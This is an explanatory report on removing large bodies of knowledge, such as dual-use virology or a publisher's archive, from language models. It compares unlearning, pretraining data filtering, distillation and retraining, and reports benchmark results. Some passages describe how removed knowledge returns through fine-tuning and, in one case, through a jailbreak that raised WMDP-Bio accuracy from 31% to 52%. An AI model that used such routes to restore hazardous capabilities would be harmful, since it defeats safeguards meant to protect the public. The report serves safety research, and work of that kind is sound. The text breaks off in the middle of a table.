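# Removing Large Bodies of Knowledge from Language Models: Unlearning Compared with Data Filtering, Distillation and Retraining

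## What does it mean to remove a large body of knowledge, and what are the ways to do it?

Removing a body of knowledge from a language model means making the model unable to supply that knowledge while preserving its other abilities. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers have both legal and safety reasons to remove knowledge. European data protection law gives people broad rights to demand that companies delete their personal data. Publishers have sued AI companies for training on their articles. Governments and AI companies worry that a model with expert knowledge of viruses could help someone make a weapon.

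Removing knowledge from a model is harder than deleting a record from a database, because a model doesn't store each training document in one known place. Each document changes many weights slightly, and later documents change the same weights again. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single document's effect on a model, and that removal in the strict sense means training a new model on data without that document. This is often too expensive for a large model, and the search for cheaper methods is called *machine unlearning*. It entered policy discussions around 2016 as a way to honour deletion requests under privacy law, and has since spread to copyright and dangerous knowledge.

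### The stages of training, and where removal fits in

Developers train a large model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. The K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models, which publishes its data and code along with its models, describes these stages in *K2-Horizon* (2026). In *pretraining*, the team trained its largest model from untrained weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computing. In *annealing*, which the K2 Team and many others call midtraining, the team then continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition,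 and defines it as a phase shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning and more specialised in its data than pretraining. The last stage, *fine-tuning*, is further training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, which might teach the model to follow instructions or use software tools. Throughout training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's state at one point in training. The K2 Team released 380 of them for its six models.

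A developer can take documents out of the corpus before pretraining, arrange training so that later removal takes little compute, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or alter the weights of the finished model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also includes methods that work while the model is in use, such as filters that screen questions and answers. Filters can be a sensible safeguard for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But they leave the weights unchanged, and anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose weights are public, can run it without the filters.

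### Removing documents and removing a capability

"Make the model forget X" can be a request about documents or a request about abilities, and the two need different tests.

The document-level request has an exact definition. Let D be the training data and F the *forget set*, the documents whose influence should be removed. The rest of the data, D \ F, is the *retain set*. *Position*, a paper on terminology by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), compares two models. Unlearn(Train(D), F) is trained on all the data and then made to unlearn F, while Train(D \ F) is trained only on the retain set. *Exact unlearning* requires both to have the same probability distribution. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. *Approximate unlearning* only requires the distance between the distributions to stay below some tolerance τ,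 and researchers may measure that distance in the weights or in the model's behaviour. For large language models, approximate unlearning usually has no proven tolerance, and the developer changes the weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had not been trained on the target.

With a capability, the developer often has no list of documents to start from because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out, a fact or skill may come from records that nobody has identified. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines the forget set as a collection of examples that display the unwanted ability, and the retain set as a collection that displays the wanted ones. Neither has to come from the original training data. The standard of comparison, which researchers call the *oracle model*, is a model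 trained from scratch on data from which the target is perfectly absent. For a document-level request, that data excludes the listed documents, while for a capability it excludes everything directly related to the capability, whoever wrote it.

Achieving one of these aims does not always achieve the others. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Even without the studio's images, it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had released their own holiday photographs of him under such licences. Yoon and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the opposite problem, in which a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. Exact unlearning of those solutions would also have to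 remove that improvement, unless the remaining data would have produced it anyway. A model that merely declines to repeat the solutions does not meet this standard.

Capability requests avoid both surprises, but their boundary is vague. Bogen and colleagues observe that a student could work out formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course. Few developers would delete school chemistry, and no fixed rule determines where the target stops, so somebody has to decide. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for document-level deletion and use "suppression" or "editing" elsewhere. Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge mostly still use "unlearning" for both, so a reader of their results has to check which oracle, if any, they used to support a claim of success.

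Neither kind of removal stops a model from using information that a user supplies. A model that never learned virology may still be able to explain a virology paper pasted into the prompt.

### Three ways for a target to be large

The *removal target* is whatever the model should no longer know or be able to do. A target can be large because it contains many documents, because its *forget fraction* (the share of the training data that belongs to it) is high, or because it is broad and overlaps heavily with knowledge the developer wants to keep. Three cases show how much these measures of size can differ.

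A first example is the records of a few hundred people who have asked for deletion. If 300 people each had ten pages of about 1,000 tokens, their records would come to 3 million tokens, or one part in five million of the text on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. Hardly any other knowledge depends on these records. The hard parts are finding them all and deciding whether a document that mentions a person in passing belongs to the set. Even after a perfect deletion, the model can still guess at someone's health from what it has learned about similar people, and some privacy regulators treat such guesses as personal information too.

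The target may also be a large publisher's archive. The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations were still in litigation with OpenAI in July 2026, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). PC Gamer reports that the Times's complaint alleges that one dataset for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, contained nearly 210,000 of the newspaper's web addresses, 1.23% of all its sources. The complaint also alleges that the largest dataset contained at least 16 million records from the Times and its sister titles. An archive can therefore contain millions of documents and may make up about 1% of the better parts of a corpus. It touches almost every subject, but other outlets reported most of the same events, and American copyright protects an article's wording, not its facts. Removing the archive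 should therefore leave a model's knowledge of the news largely intact. Copies and long quotations on other websites make it hard to compile a complete forget set.

The last case is dual-use virology, knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Its core is fairly small, with 24,453 documents in a widely used forget set for biology, but traces of the subject are much more widespread. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, drew up a list of keywords from those documents and found that 8.42% of the documents in their pretraining corpus contained enough of them to be flagged. Such a list also catches a lot of harmless biology, so the true forget fraction is probably well below that figure, and it depends on what the developer decides to remove. This target is hard because the same viral vectors that worry biosecurity experts also carry genes into patients in gene therapy,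 and a model that cannot discuss them is less useful to a hospital.

Researchers need a way to test for this knowledge without publishing anything dangerous, and most use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had specialists write about 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. They distinguish general biology, which a model should keep, from expert-level virology and from instructions for a weapon. The questions cover only expert-level knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge, on the theory that a model that lacks the former also lacks the latter. A low score therefore suggests that the model would be of little help to an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it would help, since the model may be unable to combine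 the facts into a workable plan.

The test has weaknesses that affect every score. It measures factual recall and leaves out laboratory images and the use of tools. Guessing strategies can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discard the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. They also add a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

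### The routes

Approximate unlearning, or simply *unlearning*, starts from the finished model. The developer fine-tunes it with two objectives, to worsen its performance on the forget set and to preserve its performance on the retain set. One common method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced under an earlier name. RMU trains the model so that its internal activations on target text move in a random direction, while its activations on other text stay close to what they were.

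*Pretraining data filtering* prevents the model from learning the target in the first place. The developer searches the corpus for target material, typically with a simple keyword list and then a small classifier for the doubtful documents. The model is then trained from scratch on the documents that pass. The more accurate the filter, the closer the result is to the oracle model.

*Returning to a checkpoint* is partial retraining. If the documents containing the target knowledge entered training late, or at a point the developer recorded, the developer only needs to resume from the last checkpoint saved before then and leave those documents out. If the knowledge is spread across all of pretraining, there may be no such checkpoint.

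*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to turn large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. In *unlearn-then-distill*, which Lee and colleagues propose, the developer applies unlearning to the teacher, then distills it into a student with fresh or partly randomised weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its behaviour.

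A developer can also *train for later removal*. One early scheme, SISA, divides the data into separate shards and saves checkpoints during training, so that deleting a document requires retraining only the part trained on it. Other designs try to confine a whole domain to weights that the developer can later remove. Developers must plan for all of these methods before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that shards and checkpoints don't help a developer who has already trained and deployed a model without them.

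### How to compare them

The first measure is how hard the knowledge is to restore. *Relearning* means fine-tuning a model on target data to bring back removed knowledge, and a model's *tamper resistance* is the number of training steps or tokens this takes. Any model will learn virology if it is trained on enough virology, so the number means little unless it is compared with the oracle model's. If the cleaned model learns the subject much faster than the oracle does, some of the knowledge was still in its weights. Lee and colleagues run the test at several learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and use the most successful attempt, since an attacker would do the same. The measure matters most for open-weight models, but it also matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

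*Collateral loss* is the loss of abilities that the developer meant to keep. Researchers commonly test for it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but serious damage to one or two subjects barely changes the average score. When virology is removed, related areas of biology need a separate check, so O'Brien and colleagues score school and college biology apart from the 53 subjects unrelated to biology.

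Finally, the main resource needed is computing, which developers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. People or programs also have to find and label the documents that contain the target knowledge. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data to unlearn, whereas filtering requires classifying every document in the corpus.

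## What happens to unlearning when the target is a whole domain?

Unlearning is a form of training, and its effect on a model depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes. Most methods add a loss on the forget set to a loss on the retain set, and they differ mainly in the forget-set loss. Lee and colleagues compare three methods that represent common approaches. Gradient difference makes the correct next token less likely, maximum entropy makes all tokens equally likely, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations.

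### How the three methods work

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. A model's *cross-entropy loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Pretraining lowers this loss. GradDiff instead minimises

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and both terms are cross-entropy losses. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the forget set while it keeps the loss on the retain set low. The trouble is that the first term has no lower limit. A probability can always move closer to zero, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the target text. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports that weights and gradients can grow uncontrollably under this loss, and proposes limits on the weights to prevent it.

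Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, has a definite end point. It minimises

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ).

The first term is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's predictions on forget text with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Once the predictions are uniform, the term is zero and stops changing the weights.

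RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The developer first picks a random direction u, a scale c and a layer to act on. The loss is then

L(θ) = average over forget text of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h_θ(x) is the activation in the model during unlearning, h₀(x) is the activation in the original model, and α sets the weight of the retain set. Training moves the activations on all forget text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little information for producing an answer. For example, in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model treated with RMU the start of a passage about bacteria in urine infections, and it continued with strings of slashes and punctuation.

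Lee and colleagues tested the three methods on small models they had pretrained themselves. They tried to remove Korean from a model trained on English and Korean. They also tried to remove multiplication and division, but keep addition and subtraction, in a model trained on arithmetic and English text.

| | Korean loss (should rise) | English loss (should stay low) | Multiplication and division (should fall) | Addition and subtraction (should stay high) |
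|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.47 | 4.94 | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| GradDiff | 30.56 | 5.03 | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| MaxEnt | 11.33 | 4.94 | 1.3% | 79.5% |
| RMU | 7.27 | 5.46 | 6.8% | 61.5% |

The language columns show results at the lowest of the eight learning rates tested, and the arithmetic columns show a setting with a good trade-off for each method. A Korean loss of 3.47 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 32. After MaxEnt, this probability was about 1 in 83,000, approaching a random guess among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. After GradDiff, it was about 1 in 20 trillion, far worse than a random guess. GradDiff was also sensitive to the learning rate. In the arithmetic model, a learning rate of 7 millionths left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83%, while 8 millionths cut it to 1.5%. At 20 millionths,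 accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%.

### What happens as the forget set grows

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of larger forget sets in *MUSE*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BBC news articles newer than the model. They then unlearned some of the articles and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. They measured utility by asking questions about the articles the model was supposed to keep.

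With the first forget set, of 0.8 million tokens, the model treated with GradDiff scored 27 for utility, against 55 for the comparison model. Gradient ascent, which is GradDiff without the retain term, and the basic form of negative preference optimisation (NPO) both reduced utility to zero. NPO is a gentler method that makes smaller updates as the forget text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Lee, Huang and colleagues then added more articles, up to 3.3 million tokens. Across four sizes, the utility of gradient ascent, NPO and their variants with a retain term fell as the forget set grew. Utility also tended to fall with each request when they split the 3.3 million tokens into four successive unlearning requests.

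Even the largest of these sets is tiny by pretraining standards. It is about as big as the records of 300 people in the earlier example. A publisher's archive of 16 million records, each 500 tokens long, would be about 2,400 times larger.

Some of the decline may also come from longer training. The MUSE experiments ran for up to ten passes over the forget set, and the researchers checked utility after each pass. With four times as much text, the model gets about four times as many updates before the first check. If the loss has no lower limit, each update can do further damage.

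A method with a fixed end point should suffer less from this, and Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that their method, UNDIAL, did. UNDIAL takes the original model's predictions on the forget text, subtracts a set amount from the raw score of each token to be forgotten, and turns the scores back into probabilities. It then trains the model to match these probabilities, which never change, so training stabilizes. On the MUSE news sets, UNDIAL kept utility reasonably high as the forget set grew, even without a retain set, while gradient ascent and NPO dropped sharply. However, Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and took the other methods' scores from the MUSE paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the advantage.

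Later studies mostly confirm that models lose more utility when the forget set is larger. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), the utility of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stayed fairly stable with forget sets of 50 to 100 items but fell more with larger ones. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images as well as text. Raising the share of data to be forgotten from 5% to 20% made forgetting more complete but always reduced utility, though a 13-billion-parameter model lost less.

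Larger models may have an advantage in unlearning a whole domain. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) unlearned the same fictional biographies from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The models forgot the biographies to a similar degree, but the larger ones kept more of their other knowledge. Because the forget set stayed the same, this doesn't show that a large model could lose a whole domain with little damage to the rest of its knowledge.

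Di Gennaro and colleagues also reran older methods on both parts of MUSE, and the results differed greatly between the two. On the Harry Potter novels, NPO with a retain term scored 67.7 for utility, against 68.7 for a model never trained on the novels. The unlearned model also answered fewer questions about the novels than that model. On the news articles, the same method scored 44.4 for utility, against 55.3 for the comparison model, and left far more knowledge of the articles than the comparison model had. The novels contain more text than the news set, so the amount of text can't explain why the news was harder.

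### Why the number of documents is a poor guide

Pal and colleagues tested how the size of the forget set affects unlearning by using only part of it. Before unlearning, their 7-billion-parameter model answered about 65% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. RMU with the full forget set reduced this to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a random 5% of the documents, accuracy averaged 28%. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell from 58.5% to 57.5% with the full set and to 56.7% with the sample. They call this similarity between the sample and the full set a *coreset effect*, a coreset being a small part of a dataset that can stand in for the whole. They also found it with NPO, and on computer security, news and books. More elaborate ways of choosing the documents were hardly better than picking at random.

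However, the small samples needed more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the full set, while a 1% sample took more than 70 passes to have a comparable effect, which is more than 70% as much text as one full pass. The method seems to need a certain amount of training on the topic, and repeated documents work nearly as well as new ones.

Pal and colleagues then reduced the data further by having a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and deleting everything else. Unlearning on these keywords alone produced most of the effect. Pal and colleagues suspect that the documents in the forget set are so alike that a few can represent the rest, and that the effect might largely disappear if the documents were unrelated. So a developer can probably suppress virology by unlearning a sample of virology papers, but unlearning the records of 15 people is unlikely to remove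 those of 285 others.

The coreset effect also suggests what unlearning does. A model learns virology from a huge number of documents during pretraining, and a small sample of papers can hardly reverse what each of those documents taught it. More likely, the model learns to recognise the topic from its vocabulary and to produce nonsense when the topic appears. If so, the breadth of that vocabulary should matter more than the number of documents. The forget set includes one passage about antibiotic resistance in common infections and another about viruses that deliver vaccines, so a method that disrupts everything resembling these passages could also damage useful medical knowledge.

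*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) separates the effect of breadth from that of the number of examples more cleanly. It compares two forget sets of 236 examples each on a 27-billion-parameter model. One covers only the target facts, while the other also includes supporting facts that help the model recover them. With all five methods tested, the broader set produced more thorough forgetting and more damage to nearby knowledge. Under gradient ascent, for example, the score for nearby knowledge was 0.857 with the narrow set and 0.745 with the broad one.

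The experiments on Korean and arithmetic fit this too. MaxEnt removed Korean, which made up half of its model's training data, with almost no effect on English. Using it to remove multiplication and division, which made up only about an eighth of their model's data, lowered performance on addition and subtraction by 8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it makes sense that multiplication is harder to isolate, since it uses the same digits and the same kinds of word problem as addition. Dual-use virology resembles the arithmetic case because it overlaps with medicine.

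### Can unlearning remove everything after a date?

In financial research, the target can be as large as everything that happened after a given date. Suppose an analyst wants to test whether a language model could have predicted the mergers of 2015. A model trained in 2024 may instead repeat what it learned about them in training. This problem is called *look-ahead bias*, and a fair test requires a model with no information from after 2014. Training one from scratch is expensive, and there may be too little older text, since much of the text used to train today's models is recent.

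Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a way round this. They leave the large model P unchanged and fine-tune two small models. One, p, is trained on information to be forgotten, and the other, q, on information to be kept. Each time the large model is about to produce a token, they adjust its raw scores, or *logits*:

adjusted logits = logits of P + α × (logits of q − logits of p).

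If p assigns a company's name a much higher probability than q does, the name probably comes from the forbidden information, so the method lowers the large model's score for it. If the two small models assign similar probabilities, the large model's score stays the same. A second version blocks the tokens whose probabilities differ most between p and q. With a 27-billion-parameter model and two 4-billion-parameter helpers, generating each token takes about 30% more compute.

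Merchant and Levy report that the method scales well, but their evidence covers much less than a whole domain. The scaling test uses the MUSE news sets, the largest of which has 3.3 million tokens. For the merger test, they started with 294 large deals and kept 41 that the large model could recall and the small one mostly could not. They split these into two groups and trained the helpers on questions and answers about specific deals. The large model then named the forgotten targets much less often, and its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% under the first version of the method.

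Their other financial experiment concerns two airlines, Southwest and United. The aim was to make the model forget information from 2014 to 2016 and keep information from 2022 to 2024. This tests whether the method can weaken outdated impressions, the reverse of removing knowledge of the future.

None of these experiments removed everything after a date, and the formula suggests that this would be difficult because the method can only suppress information on which the small models' scores differ. If the large model has learned about a merger that neither small model has, the small models' scores will be similar and the large model's information about the merger will remain in the output. To cover ten years of events, p would need to have learned nearly everything about them that the large model has, which would be hard for a model one-seventh the size. Merchant and Levy also warn that the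 adjustment becomes unreliable when the small models favor a different answer format.

The method also does not remove anything from the weights. This is acceptable for an analyst, who has no reason to switch the adjustment off, but in an open-weight model the method would protect no better than a filter.

### Why the knowledge can come back

Methods that do change the weights also often leave the knowledge in place. Pal and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, on a model that had undergone RMU with the full forget set. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 31% to 52% without any further change to its weights. Fine-tuning NPO-treated models on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news items also restored some of their biology and computer security knowledge. In some of these tests, the knowledge returned faster in models that had unlearned from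 a small sample, which suggests that using the full forget set has some benefit that the initial scores don't measure.

In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a version of gradient ascent lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set restored it to about 77%. The model's internal representations had remained largely intact. Xu, Yue and colleagues argue that small changes near the output can ruin a model's answers without destroying the features it uses to produce them.

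Xu, Yue and colleagues also sent models long series of unlearning requests, from 6 to 100, which is closer to removing a large body of knowledge. Many models then failed on both the forget set and the retain set, and in many of these cases fine-tuning restored performance on both. In other runs the loss was permanent, but the models had lost their other abilities too. Permanent loss of the target knowledge alone was very rare, and they identified one case that seemed to qualify.

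*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It describes forgetting with its method, JensUn, as almost irreversible, with little loss of utility. The paper tests JensUn on small collections of facts, including a test in which the model has to forget ten subjects at once. It also notes that stronger unlearning settings often break the model. It is unknown whether JensUn would work on a domain as broad as virology.

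Unlearning may fail only because current methods are crude, and a better method might make the model behave exactly like an oracle. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. For comparison, they trained a third model in the same way, starting from random weights.

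Both students' outputs came to match those of the oracle, a model that had never seen Korean, almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on about 8 million tokens of Korean, at ten learning rates. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the oracle.

In the arithmetic version, the models had 300 million parameters, and the oracle was trained on extra English text in place of multiplication and division. The former reference model again relearned much faster than the other two at every learning rate.

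The student with random starting weights makes the experiment convincing. Both students had the same teacher and the same kind of training, but only the reference model, which had previously been trained on Korean, relearned it fast. Its advantage must therefore come from its starting weights, not from a slightly imperfect match to the oracle. Some of that advantage could be a general readiness to learn another language rather than leftover Korean, but either would help someone who wanted the ability back.

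Many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. When training starts from a model that has the knowledge, a small adjustment that hides the knowledge is enough to make the outputs right, and after that nothing in the training pushes the weights to remove it. The models in this experiment are very small, so it doesn't establish how large the head start would be in a modern model, but it shows that matching an oracle's behaviour isn't sufficient for tamper resistance, however good the unlearning method. Unlearn-then-distill builds on the finding that the student with random weights relearned slowly.

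## How is a domain kept out of pretraining, and what else is lost?

The main argument for filtering pretraining data is that a model never trained on virology has no leftover virology in its weights for fine-tuning to bring back. The hard part is finding the target text among hundreds of millions of documents. The model is also not trained on any harmless text that the filter removes by mistake.

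Many developers already filter in some form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed personal data and "not safe for work" content, but left filters for specific harms to future work. Developers of biological models, which process genomes or proteins, have gone further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes plants and animals). In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the leading language model companies. Several mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filtering worked.

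### A two-stage filter for dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues published the details of their own filter. Its first stage uses the blocklist of keywords from the biology forget set. To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. This stage flags any document that contains at least two of the terms, and it takes very little computing.

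In the second stage, ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the target knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in other forms, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, exams and articles. The filter removes a document if the classifier gives any part of it a probability above about 1%.

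The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data, which included many scientific papers. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it used the classifier to keep some flagged documents, so it removed only 4.96% of documents at that stage. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data trained on a little of the remaining text twice.

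| | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When it has to rate each answer without seeing the others, the model trained with the strong filter scores at chance (25%). On the multiple-choice questions, both filtered models score 9 or 10 points above chance, perhaps because they can still rule out some answers. They probably scored lower than the unfiltered model because they lacked the knowledge, not because they had seen fewer questions in this format. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects, its score rose by only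 2 points, about as much as the unfiltered model's.

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. That score seems to be volatile, since the fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions also raised it by 8 to 10 points. The gain is therefore poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model also had fairly limited knowledge to begin with, scoring 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of similar size, scored 72%.

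### How much harmless text goes with the target?

A filter's *recall* is the share of target documents it catches, and its *precision* is the share of the documents it removes that are targets. On a set of labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. At those rates, for every 1,000 target documents, it would remove 980 of them and about 1,250 harmless documents.

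On the real corpus the precision is probably much lower. More than a third of the test documents were targets, whereas targets are rare on the web, so there are many more harmless documents for the filter to flag by mistake. Another of O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed only flagged documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be targets, and these made up 0.94% of the pretraining corpus. If that is roughly the true share of targets, only about one in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed was a target. The corpus had 410 million documents, so the filter would have removed about 31 million harmless ones. With a recall of 98%, it would also have missed about 70,000 targets.

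O'Brien and colleagues randomly sampled the documents that even the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. The sample included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Mistakes like these waste data, but they are spread over many subjects that other documents also cover, which may be why the general scores hardly changed. Mistakes concentrated in one subject close to the filtered one should do more harm.

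*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, did best with 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they ran the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. Models trained on data from this combined filter knew slightly more about the weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier test was misleading because language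 models had written its documents, which may differ from real ones. Any recall figure from a test set is open to the same doubt, since the test documents may not match the corpus.

With the small classifier alone, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

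Filtering at this threshold caused no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or harmless natural science. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance on natural science (chemistry and biology). The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so the study provides little evidence about how well filtering would work on a model with expert knowledge.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

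A filter that can only keep or discard whole documents will always make some mistakes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and measured how the two mix in a corpus of educational web pages. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so discarding them also removes a lot of harmless text. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter still lets through many short medical passages.

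Their alternative is to filter individual tokens. To get labelled examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into separate features, and picked out 600 features that respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the corpus. The classifier reads text in both directions because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words before and after it.

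Training can use the labels in two ways. *Loss masking* keeps the medical tokens as context but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. This leaves sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the context. *Removal* also excludes the medical tokens from the loss, but replaces each one with a placeholder. This prevents the model from learning from them as context, but leaves gaps in the text.

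Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a *compute slowdown*. For a model trained on filtered text with compute C, they used their unfiltered models to estimate the compute C′ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. The slowdown is C / C′. For the largest models, it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

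The token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. If developers increase model size and training data in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then makes a model of 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medicine as one of 20 million, and a 30-fold slowdown makes it comparable to one of 330 million. The losses differ by less than these ratios, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19%. The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

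The effect shows more directly in the filtered models' answers, which scored close to chance on two medical exams. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the answer from a model trained with loss masking was bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The slowdown relative to unfiltered models grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. But when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly medical and training a larger model, but removing that much text also makes the model worse at everything else.

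### What happens to biology?

Biology is the subject most at risk when a developer filters out medicine. In Rathi and Radford's multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. They also compared token filtering with document filtering at many thresholds, using models with 521 million parameters. Among models equally weak in medicine, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better.

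Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide an independent measurement in *DETER*. They mainly study a different method, but they also trained baseline models with document filtering and token filtering. The document filter removed the documents that were most strongly medical, up to 20% of the corpus. The token filter removed 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering. A higher number means worse answers.

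| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Document filter: general | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology | Token filter: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
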